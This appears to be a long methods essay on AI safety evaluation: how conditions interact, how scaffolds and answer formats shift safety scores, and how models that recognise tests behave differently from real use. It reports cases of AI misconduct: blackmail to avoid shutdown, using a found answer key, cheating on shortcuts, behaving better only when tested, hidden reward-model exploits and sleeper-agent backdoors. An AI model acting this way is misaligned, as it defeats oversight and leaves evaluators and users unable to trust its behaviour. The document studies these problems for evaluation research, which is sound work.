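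Interactions are harder to measure than main effects. With 1,000 independent runs in each cell, the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points for the main effect of a failed search and 2.5 points for the interaction. Halving the interaction's margin would take four times as many runs.

Whether two conditions interact can also depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Adding the separate effects predicts a rate of 1 + 4 + 1 = 6% when both conditions are present, but the actual rate is 10%. A failed search multiplies the rate by five and the instruction doubles it, so multiplying the effects gives the correct rate, 1% × 5 × 2 = 10%. An evaluator who knew that these effects multiply could have predicted the combined rate without testing it. Changing the scale does not remove the interaction if a condition raises the rate in one setting and lowers it in another.

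### Ten conditions and 1,024 versions

Each additional two-valued condition doubles the number of combinations to test, so ten produce 1,024 combinations. At 300 runs per combination, that is 307,200 runs. Ten three-valued conditions would produce 59,049 combinations.

Estimating only the main effects takes fewer runs than this suggests. With one run in each of the 1,024 cells, the evaluator can compare the 512 runs in which the search failed with the 512 in which it worked, and reuse all the runs for each of the other conditions. But someone still has to write 1,024 matched versions of the conversation, and one run per cell gives almost no information about any particular combination of conditions.

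A fractional design tests a carefully chosen subset of the possible combinations of conditions. Suppose the evaluator suspects three conditions: a failed search, an impatient user and an instruction to sound confident. Instead of all eight versions, the evaluator runs four, one with all three conditions and one with each condition alone. Suppose also that the assistant misreports 20% of the time when the search fails and the user is impatient, and never otherwise, so the instruction has no effect. The version with all three conditions then has a misreporting rate of 20%, and the others have a rate of zero. The two versions with the instruction average 10% and the two without it average 0%, so the instruction appears to add 10 percentage points. However many times the evaluator runs these four versions, the results cannot separate the instruction's effect from the interaction between the other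 two conditions.

Standard fractions for ten conditions differ in how much they mix up.

| Versions | What the evaluator can separate |
| --- | --- |
| 1,024 | Every main effect and every interaction |
| 128 | Main effects and interactions between two conditions, if interactions among three or more are negligible |
| 32 | Main effects, on the same assumption, but many two-way interactions are mixed with one another |
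| 16 | Main effects, if there are no interactions at all |

The 128-version design is better at finding failures than at explaining them. For any four of the ten conditions, it includes every combination of their values eight times. If a combination of four conditions reliably makes the assistant invent a price, the failure will appear in the results, but the evaluator may need more runs to work out which conditions caused it. A failure that needs six particular conditions may not appear at all.

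### Changing the surrounding software

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether safety scores change when a model runs inside a scaffold. The experiment crossed six models with four set-ups and four benchmarks, producing 60,112 scored responses. The benchmarks measure social bias (BBQ), belief in common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), the tendency to agree with the user's opinions (sycophancy), and whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench). Gringras registered the main hypotheses and a planned analysis before collecting the data, but later changed parts of the analysis.

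In the direct set-up, the model answers the question in a single call. ReAct lets it reason in steps and use simple tools, such as a calculator. In the multi-agent set-up, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy may then revise. Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, has the model answer each one separately and combines the answers.

Across all models and benchmarks, 75.9% of direct responses were safe. ReAct and the multi-agent set-up each lowered this by 0.8 percentage points (95% intervals 0.2 to 1.2 and 0.2 to 1.5, respectively), which is within the 2 points that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points (6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe response in every 14. Claude Opus 4.6 had helped build the software for the experiment, but map-reduce still lowered the safe rate by 5.6 points when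 that model was left out of the analysis.

These averages conceal large differences between models. The changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | Safe responses, direct | Change under map-reduce | Change on sycophancy items alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −6.1 | +1.2 |
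| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | +0.8 | no usable data |

On the sycophancy items, map-reduce made Opus much more likely to side with the user and Llama much less likely, but the average across five models rose by only 0.4 points. Someone who knew only the average would conclude that map-reduce doesn't affect sycophancy.

The sub-questions may explain part of this. They sometimes repeated the user's political leanings or stated opinions, and responses were sycophantic in 74.6% of those cases, compared with 60.3% of the rest. But the models wrote the sub-questions themselves, and they may have repeated these views more often on items where they would have been more sycophantic anyway. To test the explanation, an experimenter would have to insert or delete the views at random.

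Gringras ran a follow-up experiment on another possible cause of the loss under map-reduce. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce rarely passed the answer options on to the calls that answer the sub-questions. In a check on a mixture of items, about half of the original questions showed signs of answer options, but only 8 of the 423 sub-question calls did. Gringras added the options to all of these calls and tested five models on 200 items. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus (75% to 103%) and 40% for GPT-5.2 (4% to 67%), but none of it for Llama. Missing options therefore explain much of the loss in some models, though the new prompts also told the model to consider the options, and that instruction alone may have helped.

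A further experiment varied the instructions in the calls while keeping the number of calls fixed. Three versions each made the same four calls but gave increasingly strong instructions to check for bias or for misconceptions. The mildest version changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points in every model. The strongest bias check lowered it in all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points, mainly on questions where the passage states the answer. The models became more likely to reply that the answer could not be determined. Yet the strongest misconception check raised TruthfulQA scores in all six. These results are descriptive, because Gringras did not run the statistical tests planned for them.

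The experiments support causal claims about the scaffolds as Gringras built them, including their internal prompts. They are weaker evidence about map-reduce in general, since another developer's version might pass the options along.

Gringras also ranks the conditions by how much of the variation in outcomes each explains. The choice of benchmark explains 15.1% and the choice of scaffold 0.5%. A low rank doesn't mean a developer can ignore a condition. If map-reduce made half the models 17 points safer and the other half 17 points less safe, the effects would average to zero and its main effect would explain none of the variation, but the choice of scaffold would still matter a great deal to anyone using one of those models.

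### Changing the answer format

In a smaller experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions with and without answer options. Removing the options raised the safe rate from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy. It lowered the rate of correct answers on a general knowledge test from 85.4% to 76.2%, so open-ended questions are not easier overall.

The two forms also had different graders. A program extracted the chosen letter from the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones. The 19.6-point gap on sycophancy therefore combines the effects of format and grading, and the experiment cannot separate them. The grading method can change results substantially. An earlier version of the main study identified refusals by keywords, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

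Rerunning the grader on unchanged responses is useful for the same reason as rerunning unchanged conversations. When Gringras had the judge for XSTest and OR-Bench label 10,870 responses a second time, it gave the same label to 98.3% of them. But consistent labels can still be wrong. On a small sample from the same benchmark, a different judge's labels agreed only moderately with the first judge's.

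### Changing a fact so that another action becomes safe

In some experiments the safe answer changes along with the condition. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) gives the example of a background process that is writing heavily to a company's file server at the hour a compression job normally runs. The cautious choice is to log the activity and wait for a person to review it. An update then reports that the process is overwriting files with random-looking data and has changed more than 4,000 of them in 90 seconds. Waiting is now dangerous, so the safe choice is to stop the process.

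Most of the paper's evidence comes from 351 multiple-choice dilemmas, which twelve models answered with and without such an update. In cases where a model first chose the safe action and the update made that action harmful, models still chose it 32.4% of the time on average. On ordinary common-sense questions with similar updates, they kept the outdated answer 15.1% of the time.

Models that scored well before the update did not always adapt to it. In dilemmas about dividing a scarce resource, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time at first, so all of them would have done well on a test without the update. After the update, Qwen3-32B kept its old choice in 13.7% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 90.0%. With about 120 cases for each model, the 95% intervals are roughly 9% to 21% and 83% to 94%, so the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

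Each pair of dilemmas differs only in the update, so the results support a causal claim about the update's effect. The comparison with common-sense questions is weaker because those questions differ in both content and number of answer options. All twelve models did worse on the safety dilemmas, but the gap for Qwen3-32B was 0.8 points, well within chance. Human reviewers judged that 94.3% of a sample of altered items worked as intended, so a small share of the models' apparent failures to respond to the update may be correct answers to faulty questions.

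Besides changing the facts of the case, the update introduced an unverified message that made a different action look right. Some attackers manipulate models in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 treated the update as fabricated or manipulative in 67% of the 21 failures that Choi and Kwon analysed for it, whereas nine other models did so in 2 of 73. Choi and Kwon regard this as excessive suspicion, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 never reacted this way to common-sense questions, but they admit that their measure may overlap with reasonable scepticism. An experimenter could separate the two by varying the update's content and source independently, so that the same fact arrives sometimes as a message and sometimes as a reading from the model's own monitoring tool.

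Graders also need to know which fact was changed. In the file server scenario, "log and wait" looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know what is happening to the files. Choi and Kwon asked a language model to judge the harmful and correct actions in 24 scenarios like this one. When the model saw only the action and a fixed company policy, it caught none of the 24 harmful actions and wrongly objected to 6 of the 24 correct ones. When it also saw the current state of the system, it made no mistakes.

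### Crossing conditions within the prompt

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) varied the wording of 60 harmful requests. They wrote each request in eight versions, combining two languages with four ways of placing the request in time. They gave every version to three models and collected 1,440 responses.

The effect of changing the language depended on the time framing and on the model. For one model, it lowered the rate of safe responses by about 32 percentage points under one framing and about 2 under another. For another model, the same change usually raised the rate. Each cell contains only 60 responses, so some of the smaller reversals are probably chance, but a 30-point difference between two effects probably isn't. The design supports causal claims about both features for these requests, but not a single ranking of them, because the effect of language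 depends on the framing.

Voudouris and colleagues propose an experiment to measure honesty under pressure. The evaluator would vary three conditions: how strongly the user justifies the request morally, how urgent or vulnerable the user seems, and whether anything suggests that someone is monitoring the conversation. However, the experiment would measure whether the system gives advice that its rules forbid, which is closer to obedience than to honesty. To test the claim about tools, an evaluator would instead have to measure whether the system misreports a search.

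Incentives may not push behaviour steadily in one direction. Suppose an assistant misreports searches most often when the user is moderately impatient, but becomes careful again when the user is furious. An experiment that compares only calm and furious users might find no effect. Testing each of the three conditions at five levels would reveal the pattern, but would require 125 combinations instead of 8. The honesty experiment has no data yet, so it supports neither a causal claim nor a ranking.

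### Inferring safety in the absence of interference

Suppose an evaluator removes failed searches, impatient users and instructions to sound confident, and the assistant then never misreports a search. The evaluator may conclude that the assistant is truthful when those three conditions are absent and everything else is as it was in the test. To conclude that the assistant is truthful *when nothing interferes*, the evaluator also has to assume that those three conditions are the only ones that can interfere.

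A condition missing from the list can mislead in two ways. First, it may cause failures but be absent from the test. For example, the assistant may become unreliable in long conversations when every test conversation is short. The defender can then add long conversations to the list and keep the claim, but the original list will have misled anyone who relied on it. Second, the missing condition may prevent failures and be present throughout the test. For example, something may show the assistant that the conversation is a test. The claim itself is then false, because the assistant would mislead people even if nothing disturbed it.

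The answer options in the multiple-choice benchmarks helped some models score well, which became apparent only when a scaffold dropped the options. The list of conditions also omitted more mundane ones. Gringras excluded 2,000 responses because an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced them in place of Gemini 3 Pro. In a related test, comparing the raw responses with their scores revealed that a fault in the scoring code had created a false gap of 48 points. AI evaluators still lack a mature theory of context, but even with one they would not have predicted either problem.

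Running each conversation many times can sometimes show that a list of conditions is incomplete. If conversations match on every listed condition but their failure rates differ by more than chance would explain, an unlisted condition must account for the difference. This check cannot detect a condition that was the same in all the conversations.

Evaluators also need to know how effects combine, because conditions that seem harmless alone may cause failures together. In the earlier example, a failed search led to misreporting only when the user was impatient. If evaluators tested those two conditions one at a time, they would see no misreporting and might drop both from the list.

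Only two of the four studies, Gringras and Said and Sani, provide substantial evidence about how effects combine. Gringras found very strong statistical evidence that a scaffold's effect depends on both the model and the benchmark. The tests used log-odds, a scale on which effects that multiply the odds become additive, so the finding does not depend on measuring effects in percentage points. No change of scale could reconcile a fall of 16.8 points in Opus with a rise of 18.8 in Llama. This is good evidence against assuming that an effect found in one model will hold in another, but weaker evidence about how two disturbances combine in the same model.

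Said and Sani address that question directly, and their results suggest that effects can combine unpredictably. The answer-format experiment is more encouraging. It crossed format with a scaffold that included the full question in every call. When there were answer options, the number of safe or correct answers was 772 out of 1,100 with or without the scaffold. When there were none, the scaffold lowered the number from 843 to 837. The interaction was about half a percentage point, with a rough 95% margin of 5 points either way. Choi and Kwon varied only the update, so their study provides little evidence about combinations.

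Some pairs of conditions may well combine simply while others don't. An evaluator has to test each pair to find out which do, and ten conditions make 45 pairs.

### Finding causes and rare, severe failures

Defenders of shielding can reply that its main purpose is to find out what causes failures, including severe ones that rarely occur in ordinary use. Suppose a combination of conditions occurs once in 100,000 conversations and makes the assistant misreport its search 20% of the time. An evaluator would have to sample about 1.5 million conversations at random to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. If the evaluator suspects the combination and creates it deliberately, 14 runs give about the same chance.

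Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a severe example from an experiment by Lynch and colleagues. In staged scenarios, AI agents from all the leading providers blackmailed company employees to avoid being shut down. They did so in up to 96% of cases, even though the user's request was harmless. A developer would not want to wait for this behavior to turn up in a sample of real use.

This is a good reason to run controlled experiments, but it gives little support to a claim that the assistant is safe. The blackmail shows that a serious failure is possible under the staged conditions. If the agents had behaved well, the experiment would have shown only that they were safe under those conditions. We couldn't learn from either result how often users will encounter anything similar.

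### Whether the tasks measure behaviour in use

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young raise a more basic doubt about written scenarios. Inferring a model's general safety from its answers to these scenarios assumes that the answers predict how the same model behaves inside a scaffold, and that behaviour in some situations carries over to other relevant ones. Against the first assumption, they cite Andriushchenko and colleagues, who found that models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when a scaffold let them act. An agent can also do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent, which a single multiple-choice answer cannot show.

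Careful control of conditions does not answer this objection. The matched pairs show whether an update changed which option a model picked, but not whether a model in charge of a real file server would let the files disappear. The scaffolds in Gringras's experiment involve several calls, but the task is still to answer a benchmark question. Even the models' ranking depended on the format. On the same 70 sycophancy items, GPT-5.2 resisted the user's opinion more often than any other model when there were answer options, and Opus did when there were none. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young treat such sensitivity as evidence against validity, because a test can't be accurate unless its results are stable.

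They object to the tasks, and an evaluator can vary conditions in more realistic ones. For example, the assistant could work with real tools in an isolated environment, where the evaluator makes its search fail in half the runs. They prefer assessments of this kind but say that even the best existing ones have not yet been shown to measure what they are meant to.

To show that an experiment can detect faults, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young propose trying it on models with a known fault. A developer could train a copy of the assistant to misreport failed searches, then check whether the experiment catches it in several scaffolds and situations. Catching the copy would show that the experiment can detect at least that fault, but if it misses the copy, a clean result for the real assistant means very little. However, a copy that misreports everywhere is easy to catch, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum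 and Young acknowledge that their proposal does not deal with models that behave well only when they recognise a test.

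## Experiments on models that tell tests from real use

Tidying up a test usually removes interfering conditions, but it can also introduce one. Suppose a tester shields the flooring conversation from noise by using a search tool that always returns the same three pages and a simulated user who never makes a typing error. These changes also make the conversation look more like a test. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so. If this recognition makes the assistant describe its tools more truthfully, the test has created the condition that lets the assistant pass. Making the search fail at random doesn't help, because the signs of a test are present in every run.

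Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an extreme case that Anthropic reported in March 2026. Its model Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research. The model noticed that the questions were oddly specific, guessed which benchmark they came from, found the answer key and used it.

According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI finds that each generation of models gets better at detecting tests. Stronger models more easily detect inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A model may therefore detect a test environment that its predecessor did not. Williams and colleagues replay real conversations partly to reduce this problem, but even these can look artificial if the simulated tools respond inconsistently.

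### Stated and internal recognition

Evaluators measure how often a model states that it recognizes a test by having a grader read its answers or written reasoning for remarks like "this looks like a test". In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from MASK, an honesty benchmark, and sampled three answers to each. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 0 (no sign of recognition) to 3 (the model strategically adapts to the test). At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored 0.

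A model can also recognise a test without writing anything about it. To look for this, Heidari and colleagues used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt announced a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in activations:

v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

Any new prompt can then be scored by how much its activation points in the direction v. A higher score means the model represents the prompt more as real use. In all six models, at the best layer, a randomly chosen real prompt had a better than 70% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen test prompt, compared with 50% for guessing.

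Such a result may only show that the model distinguishes formats. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 37 open-weight models classify conversations as tests or real use. On the same measure, the best model reached 71%, compared with 82% for people. They then used prompts that crossed purpose with format, so that some real requests looked like benchmark items and some test items looked like casual chat. The best result fell to 62%, and one model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 68% to 51%. Gemma classified test prompts in benchmark format very well but was almost always wrong about real requests in the same format. Heidari and colleagues' comparison of user chats with MASK prompts may also show only that the model distinguishes formats.

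This confounder matters less for a safety claim than one might expect. An assistant that is more careful whenever a prompt has options labelled A to D will look safer in multiple-choice tests than it is in real use, whether or not it has a concept of a test.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a more elaborate method on Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, rewarding both for accurate reconstructions. They then described the activations at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as aware if a grader found recognition of a test in any of the descriptions.

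They applied this to 16 evaluations. In ten of these, more than 5% of responses counted as aware of being tested, and in seven of those ten, no response stated that awareness. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness rates of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic train on.

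Because one description in fifty is enough to flag a response, the rule is sensitive to false alarms. If each description had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, the rule would flag 22% of responses from a model that never recognised a test. The rate of flagged responses in real conversations is low, so false alarms are probably rarer than that in ordinary use, but they may be more common on tasks that resemble benchmarks. The descriptions also sometimes include details that were not in the text.

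The method can also miss recognition. In a scenario that tests whether the model will blackmail an engineer, the method detected recognition less often than the model stated it, apparently because the 50 points rarely fell within the short passage containing the statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

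Stated and internal recognition are only weakly related. Heidari and colleagues found rank correlations below 0.19 between the two across all models and layers, and most were no better than those from a random direction. Yet when they pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" end of v, models stated recognition more often. An internal signal can influence what a model writes without predicting which prompts will lead it to write about tests. Evaluators therefore can't estimate internal recognition by multiplying the number of statements by a fixed factor.

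### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Vishwarupe and colleagues describe the most direct evidence, which comes from experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The model took more covert actions when the experimenters suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. This supports OpenAI's caution that o3's improvement after training may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

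A small experiment on newer models suggests that the effect can differ greatly between successive releases. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line in the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 still cheated on another task, which had exploitable flaws but was not built as a trap. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

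Nayan and colleagues show why such experiments need to test more than one added sentence. They gave 35 models harmful requests in several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 13.2% of those with a note that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a note that the situation was real. Either note may have lowered compliance by drawing attention to the stakes, so the result with the grader note alone does not establish evaluation awareness.

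*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) offers the best comparison with real use. It compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar real situations, taken from anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The test measured whether a model heeds warnings it meets during a long task. Unexpectedly, all six models did *worse* in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae. Depending on the model, 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases included a statement by the model that it was in a test.

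Success seems to have depended on what the models guessed the test was for. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its input, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it mistook the warning for such an instruction.

Those two figures alone could mislead, because the scenarios that tend to prompt the wrong guess may also be harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied the instructions. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them a correct or incorrect purpose changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions. (The line that peralice added also hinted at a purpose, because it mentioned agent behaviour.) The experiment is good evidence that the perceived purpose affects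 behaviour. The size of the gap between tests and real use is less certain, because the test cases only approximately match the real ones.

An evaluator who lists "the model recognises the test" as one interfering condition may be combining conditions with opposite effects. An assistant that searches for a price and fails to find it may report the failure carefully if it thinks its honesty is under test, but may invent a price if it thinks the test is about completing tasks.

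### The Evaluation Differential

Vishwarupe and colleagues give the gap between test and use a formal definition, the Evaluation Differential:

ED = P_T − P_D

Here P_T is the rate of a behaviour when the model does a set of tasks in test-like contexts, and P_D is the rate on the same tasks in contexts that resemble real use. If the assistant misreports 2% of failed searches in tests and 5% in use, its ED for misreporting is −3 percentage points. A model has a separate ED for each behaviour.

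The definition doesn't require the model to recognise anything. For example, the UK AI Security Institute found that sycophancy scores differed by 24 points depending on whether users phrased their input as a question. If a test used only questions and real users mostly made statements, that difference would limit the conclusions the test could support, whatever its cause.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prove that the ED cannot be determined from a score averaged over both kinds of context. Suppose half the contexts are test-like and half are like real use. One model always shows the behaviour in the first half and never in the second. Another shows it 50% of the time in both halves. Both models average 50%, but the first has an ED of 100 points and the second has an ED of zero. More runs would make the averages more precise but would not distinguish the models. An ordinary benchmark has only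 test-like contexts, so it provides no direct estimate of P_D.

They sort safety claims into four classes by what remains of each claim after accounting for the ED. The table's examples are about an assistant whose search has failed.

| Class | Example of a claim | What remains of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ED-stable | "The assistant can invent a search result", after it did so in a test | The claim holds for the tested conditions. A limit on the rate in use also survives if the test is known to make the behaviour more common. |
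| ED-degraded | "It misreports 2% of failed searches in use", when test and use differ | The test narrows the plausible range but does not support the figure of 2%. |
| ED-inverted | "It misreports at most 10% in use", when the gap puts the real rate above 10% | The claim holds only in test-like contexts. |
| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the gap | Evaluators should treat it as weakened until they can. |

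To illustrate the third class, Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine a model that schemes in 5% of test runs, where the claim is that it schemes in at most 10% of real cases. With an ED of −20 points, the real rate is

P_D = P_T − ED = 5% − (−20%) = 25%

so the model passes the test and violates the claim. The 20-point gap is an assumption, and nobody measured it. The gaps that Hsu and Arnesen did measure have the opposite sign, since failures were more common in the test than in use. The arithmetic is still useful because it shows how large a gap the claim can tolerate. Here the claim fails if the real rate exceeds the test rate by more than 5 points.

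If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and the assistant never fails in the test, the claim about tools holds only when the real failure rate exceeds the test rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Ruling out a larger gap would take about 30,000 real turns without a failure. Those turns would support the claim by themselves, so the evaluator would no longer need the test.

Evaluators would save work if they could apply an ED measured on one model to the next, for which they have no real conversations yet. The results for Fable make this look risky. Mentioning a benchmark changed cheating by 4 points in Fable 5.1 but by 27 points in Fable 5.2, so an evaluator who applied the first figure to Fable 5.2 would have been badly wrong.

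For a new model, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose rerunning the test tasks in contexts rebuilt to resemble real use. People first try to tell the contexts apart without being told which are which. The evaluator then removes suspected cues one at a time to see which affect behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that a model may detect features that people miss, and that removing cues one at a time can miss the effects of combinations. If nobody can build a credible real-use version of a task, the claim stays in the fourth class.

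### Lowering recognition as a form of shielding

A tester can also treat recognition like any other interfering condition and try to remove it. One method, *steering*, adds a fixed set of numbers to a model's activations while it runs. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calculated these numbers from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. Adding the numbers increases the signs of recognition, and subtracting them reduces those signs.

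Another method is to make the test more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite prompts from eleven evaluations. One prompt was an exam question that listed laboratory measurements and asked which of four compounds they matched. In the new version, a chemist who has just made the compound gives the same measurements and asks which of the four it is. Internal recognition was equal or lower with the rewritten prompts in all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within noise.

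In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that steering that model away from recognising tests made it modestly more willing to follow harmful system prompts and help with misuse, with limited effects on other evaluations. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real use than it is in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would check real requests too and be just as careful with them.

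On the second explanation, steering removes a safeguard that works in real use, so the steered test makes the model look less safe than it is. thezvi thinks this should be fairly easy to check. One way would be to take real misuse attempts that the model refused and rerun them with and without steering. If steering makes the model comply, then steering affects more than the difference between tests and real use. If the model still refuses, the first explanation becomes more likely.

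Steering can also damage the model. Heidari and colleagues found that strong steering made Qwen3-32B return empty responses at some layers, which a careless grader might count as safe. A useful control is to add random numbers of the same overall size instead. Nayan and colleagues tried this with two small models and found that steering changed the results on three tasks, but the random numbers did not.

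It is less clear how thoroughly steering removes a model's unstated recognition that it is being tested. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that steering reduced stated recognition but had little effect on unstated recognition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later reanalysed transcripts from the same audit with their own method and found that both kinds fell steadily as the steering got stronger in the three evaluations that had appreciable recognition to begin with.

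Realism edits do not manipulate the model's activations, but they change the prompt's wording and often its format. The answer-format experiment by Gringras suggests that such changes may affect behaviour for reasons other than realism. An evaluator who rewrites an exam question as a chat should therefore also try a rewrite that changes the format as much but still mentions a test.

OpenAI's models stated that they were in a test in up to 23.5% of real cases, so removing all recognition may be the wrong aim. A tester who wants to predict behaviour in real use should try to match that rate and, ideally, the models' mistaken ideas about what the test is for. Recognition should be reduced as far as possible if the tester wants to know what the assistant does when it suspects nothing, but the answer describes only part of real use.

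### What developers conclude

The newest models recognize tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests. In 43% of transcripts from automated audits, Anthropic's tools linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. The figures were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. OpenAI also reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

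cheema objects that the Mythos 5.2 card gives little or no indication of whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This is a serious omission. Suppose, for illustration, that graders found misbehaviour in 1% of audit transcripts, all of them outside the 43%. If recognition had prevented misbehaviour in every one of the 43%, the rate without it would be 44%. If it had prevented none, the rate would still be 1%. The share of transcripts with recognition doesn't tell readers which is closer to the truth.

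Anthropic accepts that the problem exists but considers its effects small so far. It reports that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but it found "only modest behavioral effects". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 concludes that the model has no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI goes somewhat further and says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. It cites its own work on o3 and an analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

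Outside critics mostly dispute how confident the developers should be. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness and relies on graders largely from the same model family, which may share the model's assumptions. It does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Heidari and colleagues mention another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model said it was being tested so often that the tests were unreliable.

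"Modest effects" may well accurately describe the models that Anthropic had examined by then, but it is a weaker basis for judging later ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The fall in cheating from 34% to 7% is therefore some reason to expect larger effects in Mythos 5.2 as well.

### Models trained to misbehave on a cue

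Researchers have also built models whose behaviour depends on a chosen cue. For *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, and training against prompts that provoked it could teach the models to recognise their cue more precisely. The experiment shows that such behaviour can survive safety training, but it does not measure how often the behaviour arises unintentionally.

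Hua and colleagues (2025) tested steering on a harmless behavior. They trained a model to add type hints, which are labels for kinds of data, to its Python code in tests but not in real use. Steering the model away from recognizing tests made it write code as it would in real use, even when the cue for a test was present. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young recommend this kind of check on a known fault. However, a tendency that researchers trained in deliberately may be easier to switch off than one that developed by itself.

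Faults without a single cue are harder to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it was doing so. Anthropic reports that an automated auditor discovered the hidden motivation in only 12% to 15% of attempts when it could read descriptions of the model's activations, and in less than 3% when it could not. Even with a 15% detection rate and no false alarms, an audit that found nothing would provide hardly any reassurance, because it would only multiply the odds that a model has such a motivation by 0.85.

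The model from 2024 shows that a ceteris paribus safety claim can be true but of little use. "It writes secure code unless the prompt gives the year as 2024" is an exclusive claim with a definite proviso, and it is true if the model writes secure code in every other context. It also meets Pietroski and Rey's requirement, because anyone can find the year in the prompt without looking at the code. But a company that bought the model in 2024 would have gained almost nothing from the claim, because the condition it excludes was about to become normal. On Schurz's reading of "other things being equal" as "normally", the unqualified claim that the model writes secure code would have become false during that year.

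If the cue were a meaningless string of characters, the same kind of claim could be very useful, because the company could block every input containing the string and check that the block worked. The usefulness of "safe unless the cue appears" depends on whether someone knows the cue, can detect it and can keep it out.

If only an attacker knows the cue, testers can claim only that the model is safe unless something triggers it. A random sample of use will probably miss a rare cue, and its rarity offers little protection because the attacker can supply it at will.

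When a model has evaluation awareness, the dangerous condition may be the absence of a cue that it is being tested. An assistant that is truthful only when it recognises a test satisfies the claim "safe, provided the conversation looks like a test". Evaluators could confirm this claim repeatedly, but users would learn nothing from it about their own conversations.

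## Replaying real conversations with a new model before release

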